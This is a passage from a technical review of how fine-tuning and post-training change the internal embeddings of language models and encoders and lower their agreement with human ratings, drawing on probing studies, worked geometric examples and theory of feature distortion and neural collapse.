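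*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure the probability that models gave to each person's actual responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. In three model families, post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but in the Qwen family the effect grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

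Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 became more human-like after instruction tuning in the first study and slightly less human-like in the second, so the choice of models does not explain the conflict. It must come from what the researchers measured and how they questioned the models.

Suppose 60% of people say that a banjo is more like a guitar than like a drum. A base model gives "guitar" a probability of 0.60, and its post-trained version gives it 0.95. The usual penalty for a response is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the average penalties are:

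base model: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) = 0.67

post-trained model: −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) = 1.23

By this measure the post-trained model is much less human-like, because it is almost certain where people are divided. But when Studdiford and colleagues ask for an answer, its answer is "guitar" 95% of the time, while the base model's is "drum" 40% of the time. The post-trained model's less noisy answers give a cleaner map, so overconfidence can improve the result in one study and worsen it in the other.

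Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, though. If post-training only made models overconfident, their top-ranked answers would still match people's responses as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that they matched less often. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning, where people make systematic errors that developers train models to avoid. Similarity judgements, such as whether a lion is more like a bear or a car, leave little room for such errors.

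The form of the questions also matters. Studdiford and colleagues told each model to reply only with the name of an object, and base models are bad at following instructions. Gemma 3 27B probably knew more about how objects relate than its score of 0.14 before instruction tuning would imply. The previous generation's base model of the same size scored 0.37, and simple word vectors, which answer no questions, also came notably close to the human map. Some of the rise must come from models learning to answer the question. Binz and colleagues gave their models transcripts to continue, which is what base models do best, but report that the effect held with other prompt formats.

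The first study's measure is closer to Lin and Morency's, since both compare a pattern of similarities with judgements pooled over many people. Neither the first study nor the second examined the models' internal embeddings, so both are weak evidence about encoders.

### Does the training task predict the direction?

Agreement may rise when the training task rewards the distinctions that raters have to make, and fall when it does not. This hypothesis would account for most of these results.

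| Further training | Human judgements | Does training reward the same distinctions? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (Reimers and Gurevych) | Similarity of sentences | Largely | Rose |
| Entailment (InferSent) | Similarity of arguments | Not the reasons given | Fell |
| Entailment (Zhang and colleagues) | Quality of translations | Largely | Rose slightly |
| Paraphrases (Zhang and colleagues) | Quality of translations | Apparently | Fell |
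| Negation (Anschütz and colleagues) | Similarity of sentences | Only negation | Fell slightly |
| X-ray generation (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Location of a disease | No | Fell |
| Instructions (Studdiford and colleagues) | Similarity of objects | Not directly | Rose |
| Post-training (Binz and colleagues) | Responses in experiments | No | Fell slightly |
| Responses in experiments (Binz and colleagues) | Responses in new experiments | Yes | Rose |
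| Emotion or sentiment (Lin and Morency) | 52 categories | Only a few of them | Fell |

The second-last row describes Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, its predictions of human behaviour improved by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Further training can evidently make a model more human-like when researchers train it for that purpose.

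Eight of the ten rows fit the hypothesis, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anyone filling in the third column already knows the fourth, and "largely" is vague enough that this knowledge could influence the entries. The training tasks are also not a random sample. Reimers and Gurevych chose entailment pairs because earlier researchers had found that they produce good sentence embeddings. The studies also differ in their models, training data, human judgements and measures, so comparing them cannot show which difference made agreement rise in some and fall in others.

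A better test keeps the encoder and the human ratings the same and changes only the training. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, came close to this. They trained BERT to recognise analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to d", such as "electron is to nucleus as planet is to sun", using 4,930 examples, half of them true analogies and half false. One version had an ordinary classifier head. A second was trained with a loss on the cosine between a − b and c − d, which should be high for a true analogy. A third used the cosine between a − c and b − d. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the cosines of word pairs and human ratings, averaged over ten runs for the trained versions.

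| Human ratings | Untuned BERT | Classifier | a − b loss | a − c loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (similarity) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| MEN (mostly relatedness) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| WordSim-353 (mostly relatedness) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

All three versions used the same labels, but the classifier changed the correlations with human judgements very little, whereas the a − b loss nearly doubled the one for similarity. The effect seems to depend on both whether the loss acts directly on cosines and which distinctions the labels mark. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier processed all four words together, while the other two versions processed them in pairs. Petersen and van der Plas also used a significance test meant for proportions, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences are real.

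The a − c loss is a problem for the hypothesis. It taught BERT almost nothing about analogies (52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%), yet it raised agreement with human judgements of relatedness the most. Untuned BERT gives high cosines even to pairs of unrelated words, and perhaps almost any training on cosines partly corrects this.

That suggests another explanation, which is that an encoder's initial agreement with human judgements matters more than the task it is fine-tuned on. Untuned BERT's cosines had plenty of room to improve, whereas all-mpnet-base-v2 began with a score of 80 on similarity ratings and had more room to decline. This cannot explain every result, since InferSent did worse than GloVe on arguments even though GloVe's correlation was only 0.34. But if Lin and Morency's "pretrained" encoder was all-mpnet-base-v2, as seems likely, both explanations predict the drop they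 found.

The two explanations predict different results for individual categories. If the task is what matters, training on emotion or sentiment labels should have preserved or improved agreement on categories such as anger and sadness, and reduced it on others such as family and money. If the encoder lost some of what it learned in earlier training, agreement should have fallen on emotional categories too. Lin and Morency's raters scored both emotional and other categories, but the published correlations combine all 52.

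## Measurements of what changes inside a fine-tuned encoder

When fine-tuning lowers an encoder's correlation with human ratings, it may have erased information about family or money from the embeddings, or it may have rearranged that information so that a cosine with a category centroid no longer detects it. A different way of computing the scores might recover rearranged information, but only a change to the training could prevent erasure.

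Researchers have used several methods to compare the insides of encoders before and after fine-tuning. None of these studies collected human ratings of what texts express, so they can help explain the drop in agreement that Lin and Morency found but cannot confirm it.

### Probes for linguistic information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen encoder's embeddings to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the embeddings contain information about that property.

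Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, probed BERT before and after fine-tuning it separately on entailment, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and parsing (finding which word each word in a sentence depends on). The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100), and changes in those scores, for five of the eight properties they tested. The last column is for a network of the same design with random weights.

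| Property | Before | Entailment | Questions | Parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Words for the same thing | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Relation between two things | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

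No property's score fell by more than 2.9 points, and scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting, the wholesale loss of what a network learned earlier.

Their result is good evidence about grammar in a 2020-era encoder, but most of the properties are far from categories such as family or money. Even when the encoder's weights were random, the part-of-speech probe scored about 84, because a trained classifier can use very indirect clues. A probe can also give a lot of weight to a faint signal, whereas a cosine uses the embedding unchanged. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is available, but doesn't show that SenteCon's scores reflect it.

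Lin and Morency's accuracy test on the full embedding was in effect a probe, and its accuracy for emotion barely changed with fine-tuning. But they may well have trained the encoder on emotion, so this does not show whether fine-tuning preserved information about other categories.

### Changes in the top layers

Representational similarity analysis compares two encoders without training anything. It computes the cosine between every pair of items in each encoder, then correlates the two lists of cosines. A correlation of 1 means that both encoders rank the pairs in the same order of similarity, even if their embeddings contain completely different numbers.

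When Merchant and colleagues applied this to 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia, most of the change was in the top layers. After entailment training, the second-to-last of BERT's 12 layers still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. Training on question answering changed little up to layer 7, while training on parsing changed the encoder from layer 4 or 5 upwards. Freezing the lower layers and training only the top few barely reduced entailment accuracy.

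In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) put the pretrained weights back into the top layers of a fine-tuned BERT. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the model's original ability to predict hidden words.

*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) reports a similar result for MPNet, fine-tuned without labels. The test was to classify each text by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Training only the last 2 of the model's 12 layers gave almost the same accuracy as training all of them. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was highest using the representation that enters the first layer. Afterwards, only the last layers did better than that representation.

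SenteCon computes category scores from the encoder's final output, which fine-tuning changes most. Using a middle layer instead would avoid much of the change. But the 2025 results suggest that distances in MPNet's middle layers reflect meaning poorly, so the scores might be worse even before fine-tuning.

Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the embeddings of texts like the training data much more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences. SenteCon compares sentences from the training domain with centroids built from isolated words. If fine-tuning changed the sentence embeddings a lot and the word embeddings only a little, the cosines between them would become less meaningful. But this mismatch cannot be the main cause of the drop in agreement, because SenteCon+ builds its centroids from sentences in the same domain and its agreement fell at least as much.

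Representational similarity analysis is limited because it reduces all changes to one number. A similarity of 0.84 could mean that all pairs changed slightly or that a few changed drastically, and it does not show which meanings were involved.

### A case where category structure improved

The same analysis can compare an encoder with human experts, and in that comparison fine-tuning has helped. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, used posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health topics such as depression and anxiety. They trained models from Qwen3-Embedding, a current family of embedding models, to predict which community a post came from. They then averaged the embeddings of each community's posts, much as SenteCon+ averages sentences to get a centroid.

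They compared the embeddings with an expert-informed table of which symptoms go with which community. Among the mental-health communities, the correlation between embedding distances and differences in symptoms rose after fine-tuning, from 0.54 to 0.71 for the smaller model and from 0.63 to 0.76 for the larger one. The training labels named only the community, so training did not directly target this correlation. Perhaps posts from communities with shared symptoms are hard to tell apart, so training separates them less than others.

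Fine-tuning on labels evidently can preserve the relations between categories. But the models were trained to distinguish these categories, while most of SenteCon's 52 categories are not labels in MELD. Zhu and colleagues also compared the embeddings with how much each community uses LIWC's emotional, social and cognitive words. That correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.43 in the smaller model and from 0.43 to 0.41 in the larger one. The direction matches Lin and Morency's result, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence. The experts also described whole communities, and nobody rated individual posts.

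### Wider gaps between some classes, narrower gaps between others

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines how an encoder arranges the classes of a task. Its method groups embeddings into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label, then measures the distances between clusters. If every label has only one cluster, a linear classifier can separate the labels.

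In the smallest BERT tested, words from 17 part-of-speech classes formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. The standard BERT already had one cluster per label on four of the five tasks, so the training examples could be separated by label without changing the encoder. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart.

They then checked how training on one task affects the classes of another. The second task was to identify the function of a preposition, such as whether "for" expresses a purpose or a length of time. The table shows how many of the task's 40 labels moved away from or towards their nearest neighbouring label, and how well a probe could then identify the function.

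| Fine-tuned on | Moved away | Moved closer | Average change in gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition role (a similar task) | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech training gives all prepositions the same tag, so it trains the encoder to represent them more similarly. As a result, the probe lost 4.5 points, more than any probe lost in Merchant and colleagues' study. Emotion training could have a similar effect on SenteCon's categories, because an angry line about a sister and an angry line about a debt have the same label. Still, the probe kept most of its accuracy after part-of-speech training, so most of the information survived even in this unfavourable case.

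Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuned encoders arrange training texts and new texts differently. For the standard BERT, fine-tuning lowered the correlation between the gaps in the two sets from 0.97 to 0.70 for part-of-speech tags and from 0.84 to 0.57 for preposition function. This is another reason the drop in agreement might be different on dialogue that was not in Lin and Morency's training data.

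They describe the change in the upper layers as slight because the gaps still correlated with the original ones at more than 0.5. That is generous, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Their method also does not measure how texts are arranged within a cluster. If all the joyful lines end up in one cluster, it would miss the differences between those about family and those about money.

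### From grammatical clusters to positive and negative ones

Another approach is to cluster the embeddings without labels and see what the members of each cluster have in common. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, using word embeddings from each layer of three encoders and making 600 clusters per layer. They counted a cluster as grammatical if at least 95% of its words had the same part of speech.

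In BERT, the share of clusters that matched grammatical categories fell from 17.6% to 11.2% after training on the sentiment of film reviews. The loss was concentrated in the upper layers, and fewer than 5% of clusters in the final layers were still grammatical. The share that matched categories of word meaning fell from 23.5% to 17.0%. In ALBERT, which has less capacity to preserve old structure because it uses the same weights in every layer, the share that matched word meaning fell from 27.3% to 5.3%.

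Fine-tuning created new clusters in the encoders' upper layers, each made up almost entirely of words from either positive or negative reviews. Durrani and colleagues showed that these clusters affect predictions. When they put a word from one of the most one-sided clusters in front of a review sentence with the opposite sentiment, BERT's prediction flipped 41% to 45% of the time.

Positive and negative clusters also appeared after training on hate speech, but not after training on entailment. Single words often indicate sentiment or hate speech, while entailment depends on how two sentences relate. MELD's emotion and sentiment labels are more like the sentiment and hate speech tasks, so MPNet probably changed in the same way.

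These results are compatible with the probing results, which showed grammatical information almost intact, because clustering and probing measure different things. Clusters depend on the distances between embeddings, while a probe learns which directions to use and can ignore the rest. Grammar can therefore stop determining which words are close together and still be easy to find with a probe. After entailment training, for example, the part-of-speech probe lost only 0.2 points, although Durrani and colleagues report that grammatical clusters declined.

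SenteCon's cosine with a centroid behaves more like the clusters than like the probe, so Durrani and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to it. But those results concern single words rather than sentence embeddings, and the 95% threshold is strict, although the pattern held at other thresholds.

### A few strong directions

Isotropy describes how evenly embeddings spread over the available directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, measured it as

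I = (smallest F(u)) / (largest F(u)), where F(u) = Σ exp(u · w), summed over all word embeddings w

Here u takes each principal direction of the embeddings in turn. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how far the embeddings spread along them. Embeddings spread equally in every direction give I = 1. For the four embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), F is 5.09 in both directions, so I = 1. Stretching the first two to (3, 0) and (−3, 0) raises F to 22.1 in that direction and lowers I to 0.23.

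Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT on people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. This raised I, which measures how evenly the embeddings are spread across directions, from 0.000011 to 0.0041, but the embeddings were still extremely uneven. They then made the embeddings more even by removing the strongest directions. The table shows Spearman's ρ with the human ratings.

| Change to the embeddings | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
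|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Subtract the average embedding | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Also remove the 12 strongest directions | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Do both within each of 27 clusters | 0.74 | 0.64 |

In the pretrained encoder, the strongest directions lowered agreement with human judgements. After fine-tuning, they carried much of what the encoder had learned, and removing them reduced agreement. The weak directions hardly mattered after fine-tuning. When Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the weakest 700 of the 768 directions, agreement was still 0.83.

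In their experiment, the raters judged the same thing that the training rewarded, so concentrating on it improved agreement. In Lin and Morency's experiment, the training rewarded emotion or sentiment, but the raters judged 52 categories. If MPNet's strongest directions came to represent emotion, they would affect the cosine with every centroid, including those for money and family. Removing them might then improve agreement with the raters instead of reducing it. No one has reported trying this on the fine-tuned MPNet, although it would need no further training.

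Isotropy itself says nothing about meaning. It shows how unevenly the embeddings are spread, but not what the strong directions represent.

### Small changes in cosine that hide larger ones

Three more studies, all from 2026, concern generative models, which produce text instead of embeddings. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each of a model's internal vectors from a few features in a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as computer code or legal disclaimers.

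Chopra fine-tuned the model on 2,000 entailment examples and compared its internal vectors for new examples before and after training. At layer 22 of 26, the average cosine between the two sets of vectors was 0.96, but the cosine between their feature values was 0.56. After training on mathematics problems, the figures were 0.97 and 0.71.

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. If a sentence scores 0.30 on a category and its embedding turns by 16 degrees while the centroid stays fixed, the new score could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.55, depending on the direction of the turn. SenteCon's scores for different categories often lie within 0.1 of each other, so a change of this size could easily reorder them.

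Some of the features that switched on or off had nothing to do with the task. Of the ten most affected features that Chopra examined at layer 22 after entailment training, four concerned computer code. This is a very small sample, and another language model sorted the features into themes. The autoencoder was also built for the model before fine-tuning, so part of the apparent change may be only because its features describe the fine-tuned model less well.

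In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on which texts fine-tuning affects. They taught a language model 10,000 invented facts about where places are, and measured how far its internal vectors for real places moved. They measured this representation drift as 1 minus the cosine between the old and new vectors at a middle layer.

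When the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", drift reached about 11%. It stayed at about 5% when the names were random codes, and also when the names were realistic but training included self-distillation, an auxiliary loss that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy. Forgetting followed the same pattern, with accuracy on facts the model already knew falling by 10.3 percentage points with realistic names and by 2.1 with random codes.

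Fine-tuning thus did the most damage to items that the model already represented similarly to the new ones. The lines that Lin and Morency's raters judged came from the same dialogues as the training data, so they would have been especially vulnerable to this damage. But drift alone cannot show whether a change is harmful, because an embedding must also move to improve.

### Information that is present but misread

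Kaplan and colleagues note that some of the forgetting may be a failure to retrieve facts that the model still contains. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found clear cases of such a gap between what a model contains and what it outputs, in six generative models with 4 to 12 billion weights. The models did poorly when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Yet probes on their internal vectors separated the two kinds of text well.

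Laubrock measured the answers with d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when the order is reversed. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average, while the results of probes on the vectors for the text itself changed little. Post-training improved answers on another task, judging whether negated statements are true. Probes could already identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models used this information in their answers only after post-training. Further training can therefore improve or worsen how a model uses information without adding or removing much of it.

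The comparison with SenteCon is loose, because these models have further layers that turn the information into an answer, while SenteCon has only a cosine. The cosine cannot adapt when the embeddings change, so the same kind of failure is more likely in SenteCon.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for family, money and anger. "My sister slammed the door and left" has the embedding (2, 0, 1). The family centroid is (2, 0, 0.2), and the money centroid is (0, 2, 0.4) because words about debt are slightly angrier. The sentence's cosine similarity is 0.93 to the family centroid and 0.09 to the money centroid. If fine-tuning multiplies the anger number by ten everywhere and changes nothing else, the similarities become 0.83 for family and 0.88 for money, so the sentence now seems to be more about money than about family. A probe that reads only the first two numbers would give the same result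 before and after fine-tuning.

The measurements suggest that fine-tuning is more likely to lower agreement with human judgements by rearranging information than by erasing it. Probes usually found the information almost intact, while measures based on raw distances showed large changes. The part-of-speech experiment shows that fine-tuning can also erase some information about distinctions that the training labels ignore.

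No one has yet probed a fine-tuned encoder for the categories that SenteCon scores. Lin and Morency's ratings would allow a rough test. If a probe trained on some of the rated lines predicted people's ratings of the others equally well before and after fine-tuning, the encoder would still contain the information, and the drop in agreement would come from using cosine similarity to measure it. With only 100 lines, the test could detect only a large loss of information.

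## Theory: how a task loss can move category scores away from human ratings

The measurements so far suggest that fine-tuning mostly rearranges the information in an embedding. The mathematics of training explains why a classification task would do this and which directions it would affect most. We can't use it to determine what happened inside Lin and Morency's encoder, because the proofs concern much simpler networks and more than one mechanism would lower agreement. But the mechanisms would have different effects, which experiments could check.

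### The pull of a classifier on an embedding

Suppose the task head is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The head has one vector w_k for each of the K classes, and W is the matrix with these vectors as its rows. For an embedding h, the head computes

z_k = w_k · h + b_k and p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The loss is −ln p for the correct class. Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since z_k changes with h at the rate w_k, the chain rule gives

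gradient of the loss with respect to h = Σ (p_k − y_k) w_k = Wᵀ(p − y)

Training moves the embedding the opposite way. With three classes, predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class correct, the step is proportional to

0.5 w₁ − 0.3 w₂ − 0.2 w₃ = 0.3 (w₁ − w₂) + 0.2 (w₁ − w₃)

The coefficients add up to zero because the probabilities and the labels each add up to one. Every step is therefore a combination of differences between class vectors, and these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions. For MELD's seven emotions, that is at most 6 of the 768 dimensions of an MPNet embedding.

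The topic of the text enters this formula only through the predicted probabilities. If the head gives the same probabilities to an angry line about a sister and an angry line about a debt, both embeddings get the same gradient. This gradient doesn't keep the two embeddings apart or correct a change that makes one of them look more like a different category.

### Why the drift is not confined to those dimensions

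An encoder does not store a separate embedding for each text. Training has to change the weights, which all texts share, so a step that improves one embedding also moves others. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, write the result of one small training step on N texts as a product of three factors. With a linear head, the embedding of text j changes by approximately

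(η/N) × Σ M_jn Wᵀ(y_n − p_n), summed over the training texts n

Here η is the step size, and the matrix M_jn describes how far a weight change meant for text n also moves text j. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) derives essentially the same formula.

If the encoder were linear, M_jn would only multiply the pull by a number, and a step would stay within the K − 1 dimensions. In a real encoder, M_jn can also rotate the pull, so the drift can have components in any of the 768 dimensions. The class vectors in W also change during training, and this gradually rotates the space spanned by the K − 1 dimensions. The limit of six dimensions therefore applies only to the direct pull at one moment, not to the total drift.

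The drift may still be concentrated in a few directions, since Rajaee and Pilehvar found that a few directions carried much of what BERT learned from similarity ratings. An encoder trained on emotions could behave differently.

The matrix M_jn also explains how category centroids can move even though no lexicon word is a training example. If the encoder processes the single word "party" much as it processes cheerful lines about parties, training on those lines will also move the word's embedding.

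### How a label direction can reverse the scores

A small invented example shows how far this can move category scores from human ratings, even when the embeddings lose no content. Each embedding has four numbers. The first three represent family, food and work, and the fourth represents the task label, which is positive for cheerful lines and negative for unhappy ones. The line "My brother ruined dinner" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) before fine-tuning, and each category centroid has a 1 on its own axis and 0 elsewhere. People rate the line 2 for family, 1 for food and 0 for work.

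The line is unhappy, so suppose fine-tuning moves it to −3 on the label axis. In the training data, lines about family and food are mostly cheerful and lines about work are mostly unhappy, so the family and food centroids move to +1 and the work centroid to −1.

| Category | Human rating | Cosine before | Centroid after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 2 | 0.80 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −0.49 |
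| Food | 1 | 0.60 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −0.54 |
| Work | 0 | 0.00 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.67 |

After fine-tuning, for example, the family score is (0.8 − 3) / (√10 × √2) = −0.49. The correlation with the human ratings falls from 0.96 to −0.85. The line now looks like it is about work because the line and the work centroid are both unhappy.

The first three numbers of the line's embedding are unchanged, so its content is intact. Setting the label number to zero in this embedding and in all three centroids brings the correlation back to 0.96.

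Neither change would do any harm alone. If only the line had moved, all three cosines would shrink by the same factor, which would leave Pearson's r unchanged. If only the centroids had moved, the line would have no label component, so theirs would add nothing to the dot products. The harm comes from the product of the two label components, so removing the label direction from the centroids alone would repair the scores.

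The shift also does not have to be as large as −3. With these centroids, the correlation reaches zero when the line's label number is −0.4, half the size of its family number.

The result depends on the label. A cheerful line with the same content would move to +3 and get scores of 0.85, 0.80 and −0.67, which correlate with the same ratings at 0.88. In both cases a classifier could predict the label from the work score alone, which is 0.67 for the unhappy line and −0.67 for the cheerful one. Category scores can therefore become better at predicting emotion but worse at describing content, as happened in the SenteCon study.

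Subtracting each category's average score would not help here, because it corrects only a shift common to all lines, and cheerful and unhappy lines move in opposite directions.

The numbers are chosen to make the effect large. In practice, its size depends on how large the label components are relative to the content, and on whether the categories differ in their typical label. The categories probably do differ in dialogue, since people use some categories of words more often in cheerful lines and others in angry ones.

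### Feature distortion

The best-known theory of how fine-tuning damages an encoder is that it changes the features of some inputs but not others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with two linear layers. The encoder B turns an input x into features Bx, and the head v turns the features into a prediction v · Bx. Fine-tuning changes Bx only for inputs that have a component in the span of the training inputs. The features of all other inputs stay the same, but the head applied to them has been fitted to the changed features.

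A case with two input numbers and one feature can be solved by hand. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder already computes this sum, so B = (1, 1). The head is a single number v that starts at 0. All training examples have x₂ = 0, so they contain no information about how x₂ affects the output.

If only the head is trained, v rises to 1 and the network is right for every input. If both layers are trained in very small steps, v and the first number of B grow together. The difference between their squares stays at 1, and training stops when their product reaches 1, at v = 0.79 and B = (1.27, 1). The network still gives the right answer on the training data, since 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1. For the unfamiliar input (0, 1), it now outputs 0.79 instead of 1, although the encoder was perfect at the start.

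The general theorem gives a minimum for the error on new data at every moment of fine-tuning:

√error ≥ √σ × [ (a / √k) × min(φ, φ²/|w|) / (1 + |w|)² − ε ]

- σ measures how much the new data vary in the direction where they vary least.
- a measures how far the pretrained features use directions that are missing from the training data.
- k is the number of features.
- φ measures how far the starting head is from the best head.
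- |w| is the length of the correct solution.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.

The bound is informative only when ε is small, so the theorem concerns damage to features that were already good. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. Of the factors in the bound, φ is the easiest for a practitioner to change, by starting from a better head.

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers with ten sets of unfamiliar images, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a linear head, and with linear probing followed by fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy.

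| Training | Familiar kinds of image | Unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The accuracies match the theory better than the measured movement does. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, only about 11% less. In the linear model, inputs that don't overlap with the training data would not move at all, but real images of different kinds overlap a lot, and in a deep network they share weights.

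The theorem concerns the original task on unfamiliar inputs, so it does not directly predict the drop in the SenteCon study, where human raters judged other categories in lines that mostly came from the training data. It is more relevant to SenteCon's centroids, because fine-tuning may move the sentence embeddings and leave the embeddings of isolated words behind, as it does with the unfamiliar input in the example.

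### Training the head first

Linear probing before fine-tuning protects the encoder because it shrinks y − p, a factor in the formula for the change in an embedding. With seven emotions, an untrained head gives each a probability of about 1/7, so y − p has a length of 0.93. If linear probing raises the probability of the correct emotion to 0.9, the length falls to about 0.11, and the early steps of fine-tuning are much smaller. On the animal photographs, training the head first cut the movement of familiar images' embeddings from 0.0188 to 0.0011.

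Tomihari and Sato found a further reason in experiments with RoBERTa, a text encoder closely related to BERT. Linear probing made the head's class vectors much longer. On a dataset of entailment pairs, their overall size grew from 0.78 to 31. When these vectors are long, a small movement of the embedding changes the prediction a lot, so fine-tuning can reach the same predictions with less drift. Artificially lengthening the vectors also reduced the drift.

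Linear probing had the same benefit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources by training small additions to the weights. On the entailment pairs, the average change in the embeddings was 10.6 without linear probing and 4.6 with it. The formulas assume that fine-tuning changes the network only slightly, and they cover a single pass through the data.

If the drop in agreement depends on the amount of drift, the theory predicts that linear probing before fine-tuning would reduce the drop in the SenteCon study. Lin and Morency do not report trying this. It would probably not prevent the whole drop, because a linear layer on the frozen MPNet classified only 58.9% of MELD's test lines correctly. If its accuracy is similar on the training lines, y − p will still be large for many of them when fine-tuning starts.

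Limiting drift may also lower accuracy. Ren and colleagues argue that pretrained features are rarely ideal for a new task, so some drift is useful. When they fine-tuned an image model after different amounts of head training, accuracy was highest if they stopped training the head before it converged. The amount of head training that is best for the task may therefore allow more drift than is best for agreement with people.

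### Do texts with the same label become identical?

The pull on an embedding depends so little on content that we might expect long training to merge all texts that share a label. Something close to this happens, and it is called neural collapse. After a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data, the final embeddings of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart.

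If collapse were complete, an encoder trained on seven emotions would produce only seven different embeddings, and so only seven different sets of 52 category scores. Every angry line would get the same score for family, whatever it was about, and no later correction could restore the differences between those lines.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, show that the collapse can be less complete than it looks. They trained a network on small images from ten classes, but grouped the classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and gave each pair a single label. The network's embeddings collapsed into five clusters as expected, but each cluster still consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

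To recover the ten classes without the original labels, they then split each of the five clusters in two with an automatic method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier correctly labelled more than 93% of new images, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels.

Two of their other results make this less reassuring for SenteCon. VGG, one of the three network designs they tried, did not keep the finer structure. When they merged classes with similar meanings, the network mixed up some of them, such as bicycles and motorcycles, but kept others separate, such as buses and trains. An encoder might likewise separate family from money but mix up family and friends, which are distinct LIWC categories.

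The surviving differences were also small compared with the distances between the five clusters, so they would have little effect on a cosine. But Lin and Morency trained their encoder for much less time, so it was probably further from collapse than these networks.

A result from July 2026 shows when collapse is impossible. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, considers language models that predict the next word. Suppose a category contains two words, a and b, and the context helps to decide between them. The embeddings of contexts in which one of the two comes next must then differ from each other, or the model could not use the context to choose. Abrahao proves that

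D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) × I / R²

D is the average squared distance of these embeddings from their mean, and q is the average probability of a. I is the information the context gives the model about the choice, and R is the maximum length allowed for the difference between the two words' vectors in the model's output layer. For q = 0.5, I = 0.3 and R = 2, D must be at least 0.3.

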